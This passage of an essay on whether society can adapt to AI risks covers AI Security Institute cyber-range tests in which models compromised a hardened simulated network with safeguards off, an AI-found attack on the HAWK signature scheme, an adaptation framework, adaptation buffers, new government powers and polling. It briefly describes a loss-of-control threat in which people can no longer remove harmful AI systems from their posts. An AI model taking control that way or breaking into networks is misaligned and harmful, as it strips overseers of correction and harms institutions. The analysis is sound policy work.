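Slow adoption is the best-supported part of the case for continuity, but it applies to only some dangers. The journalist Derek Thompson made this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), agreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would change the labour market slowly but disagreeing with them about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They say their optimism about misuse always rested on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

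The argument that society can adapt to AI has a good precedent in automated tools that find software faults, which for years have worked on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders got more from them, partly because they had better access to their own systems. However, the argument's proponents admit that attackers were far ahead for a time in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

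The AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended range for the first time. On 1 December, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that the two OpenAI models compromised this hardened network without help in every run they completed. The median cost for the newer model was $168.

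The range had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A well-guarded bank would be harder to break into, but many schools, hospitals and small public agencies are not well guarded. Models also went from the small range to the hardest one in about eight months. By comparison, American carmakers were offering lap belts by 1956, but no state made drivers wear them until 1984.

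AI has sped up defence as well. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that an Anthropic model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for instance, would cut the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

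This was about as fast as adaptation can be, but it was easy because nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. Removing a similar weakness from a signature method that banks already used would have taken far longer.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company and a partner, Theorem, had Anthropic's model Claude write security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that other programs rely on. A computer can check such a proof line by line. In some cases, Claude first had to repair faults it found. Verifying a single operating system kernel once took experts 20 person-years, so this is a real gain for defenders.

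However, a proof guarantees only the property it states. One of these proofs shows that certain simple test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't rule out every other fault. Where Claude repaired a library, people running older copies are no safer until they install the repaired version.

Many remedies will be delayed at this last step. AI can now find a software fault and write the repair in days, but a hospital may take a year to install the repair because it has to test the new software, train staff and keep its wards open. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, but this leaves them exposed to cyberattacks for longer. Their argument is much stronger for dangers that arise from an organisation's own use of AI, such as a hospital trusting a faulty diagnostic program, because slow adoption then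 limits the harm.

### Adapting on purpose

If remedies arrive too slowly after the harm, people can start on them sooner. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which abilities developers create or how widely those abilities spread. Society can intervene at three points. *Avoidance* makes dangerous uses of AI harder or less attractive, *defence* keeps a dangerous use from causing a first harm, and *remedy* limits the wider damage that the first harm leads to.

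The researchers apply the scheme to three threats. These are some of their suggestions:

| | Election manipulation | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make interference a crime; check that social media accounts belong to people | Agree internationally to track and prosecute attackers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions |
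| Defence | Certify genuine photographs and video; detect fakes | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses; share warnings | Require human oversight; audit decisions |
| Remedy | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election | Keep backup power; prepare rapid repairs | Remove harmful AI systems from their posts |

The first two columns list ordinary public works, most of which would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The third column is different because people can remove a harmful AI from its post only while they still have the power to do so. In the worst case they have lost that power, so avoidance and defence have to work.

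Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle in which society must repeatedly identify risks, look for responses, put them into effect and measure whether they work. They call the capacity to do this *resilience*. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may be permanent. Mass unemployment, for example, could cause a political crisis that is harder to repair than the first job losses would have been.

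Developing an AI with a new ability is very expensive at first, but the cost of copying that ability then falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the wide spread of that ability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues that trying to prevent that spread permanently would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would fail anyway.

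Suppose the best model gains the ability to break into hospital networks in January, and a model that anyone can download gains it in September. Hospitals have a buffer of eight months. If they need 18 months to strengthen their systems, they will be exposed for ten. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability for a limited time and by forecasting it earlier. If developers held back the downloadable model for four months and testers forecast the ability six months before it first appeared, the hospitals would have the 18 months they need.

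Toner does not promise that adaptation will work, and she thinks our chances are poor if AI advances very quickly and several dangers arrive together. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience with others misusing powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Toner is one of the leading proponents of adaptation, yet she agrees with Bostrom that it may not be suited to the most extreme danger.

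The time to prepare for new AI capabilities may already be short. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available models trail the best models by a few months at most. They therefore argue for spending on resilience instead of trying to restrict access. The argument is good, but it also means that society has only a few months to build resilience to a new capability before it becomes publicly available.

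Governments gained new powers over models in 2026, and these could lengthen the buffers. Since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). In the United States, a June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

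Politicians have rarely acquired such powers so early in a technology's life. Cars had been killing Americans for more than sixty years before Congress let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars. But inspection powers only help if inspectors know what to look for. Lawfare has also published criticism that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make models reliably safer, and that reviewing models at release misses the risks from companies using them internally. The steamboat law of 1838 had the first fault, because it did not specify the tests.

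Narayanan and Kapoor oppose broad restrictions on releasing models, partly because they fear that governments would keep extending them. They prefer ordinary policymaking, such as money for hospital security and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Their confidence that governments will do this has fallen. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". A year later, he and Kapoor called governments' record on resilience underwhelming. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation in November and described resilience as the most neglected defence. They still think society can adapt, but they now put more stress on how much of the work remains undone.

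### Is public concern about AI fading?

Pressure from worried voters may decide whether that work gets done. On 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT appeared, ITIF published a piece called *Slow Progress Is Taking the Fear Out of Artificial Intelligence*. The timing was unlucky. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) and Pew's earlier reports give these results:

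| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT's release and then fell by only two points in two years, which is too little to call fading. Far more people used AI in 2025 than in 2023, yet concern barely changed, so the third stage of Grady and Castro's cycle, in which people use a technology and lose their fear of it, had not begun by 2025.

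Other pollsters found movement in both directions. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024, and was still 31 percent in 2025. This is the best sign of a decline, although many people had only shifted to saying that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In more recent polls by Quinnipiac University, the share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

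The Gallup and Quinnipiac figures are not directly comparable because the questions differ and Gallup offered a middle answer. But each series repeats its own question, and none shows a lasting fall that continued into 2026. All three series are American, and opinion elsewhere may have moved differently.

These questions also measure general feeling about AI, which could stay level while particular fears rise and fall. Someone who worried about cheating in schools in 2023 might worry about jobs in 2026 and give the same answer both times. To find out whether fear of an AI catastrophe is fading, pollsters would have to ask about that fear specifically, in the same words, every year.
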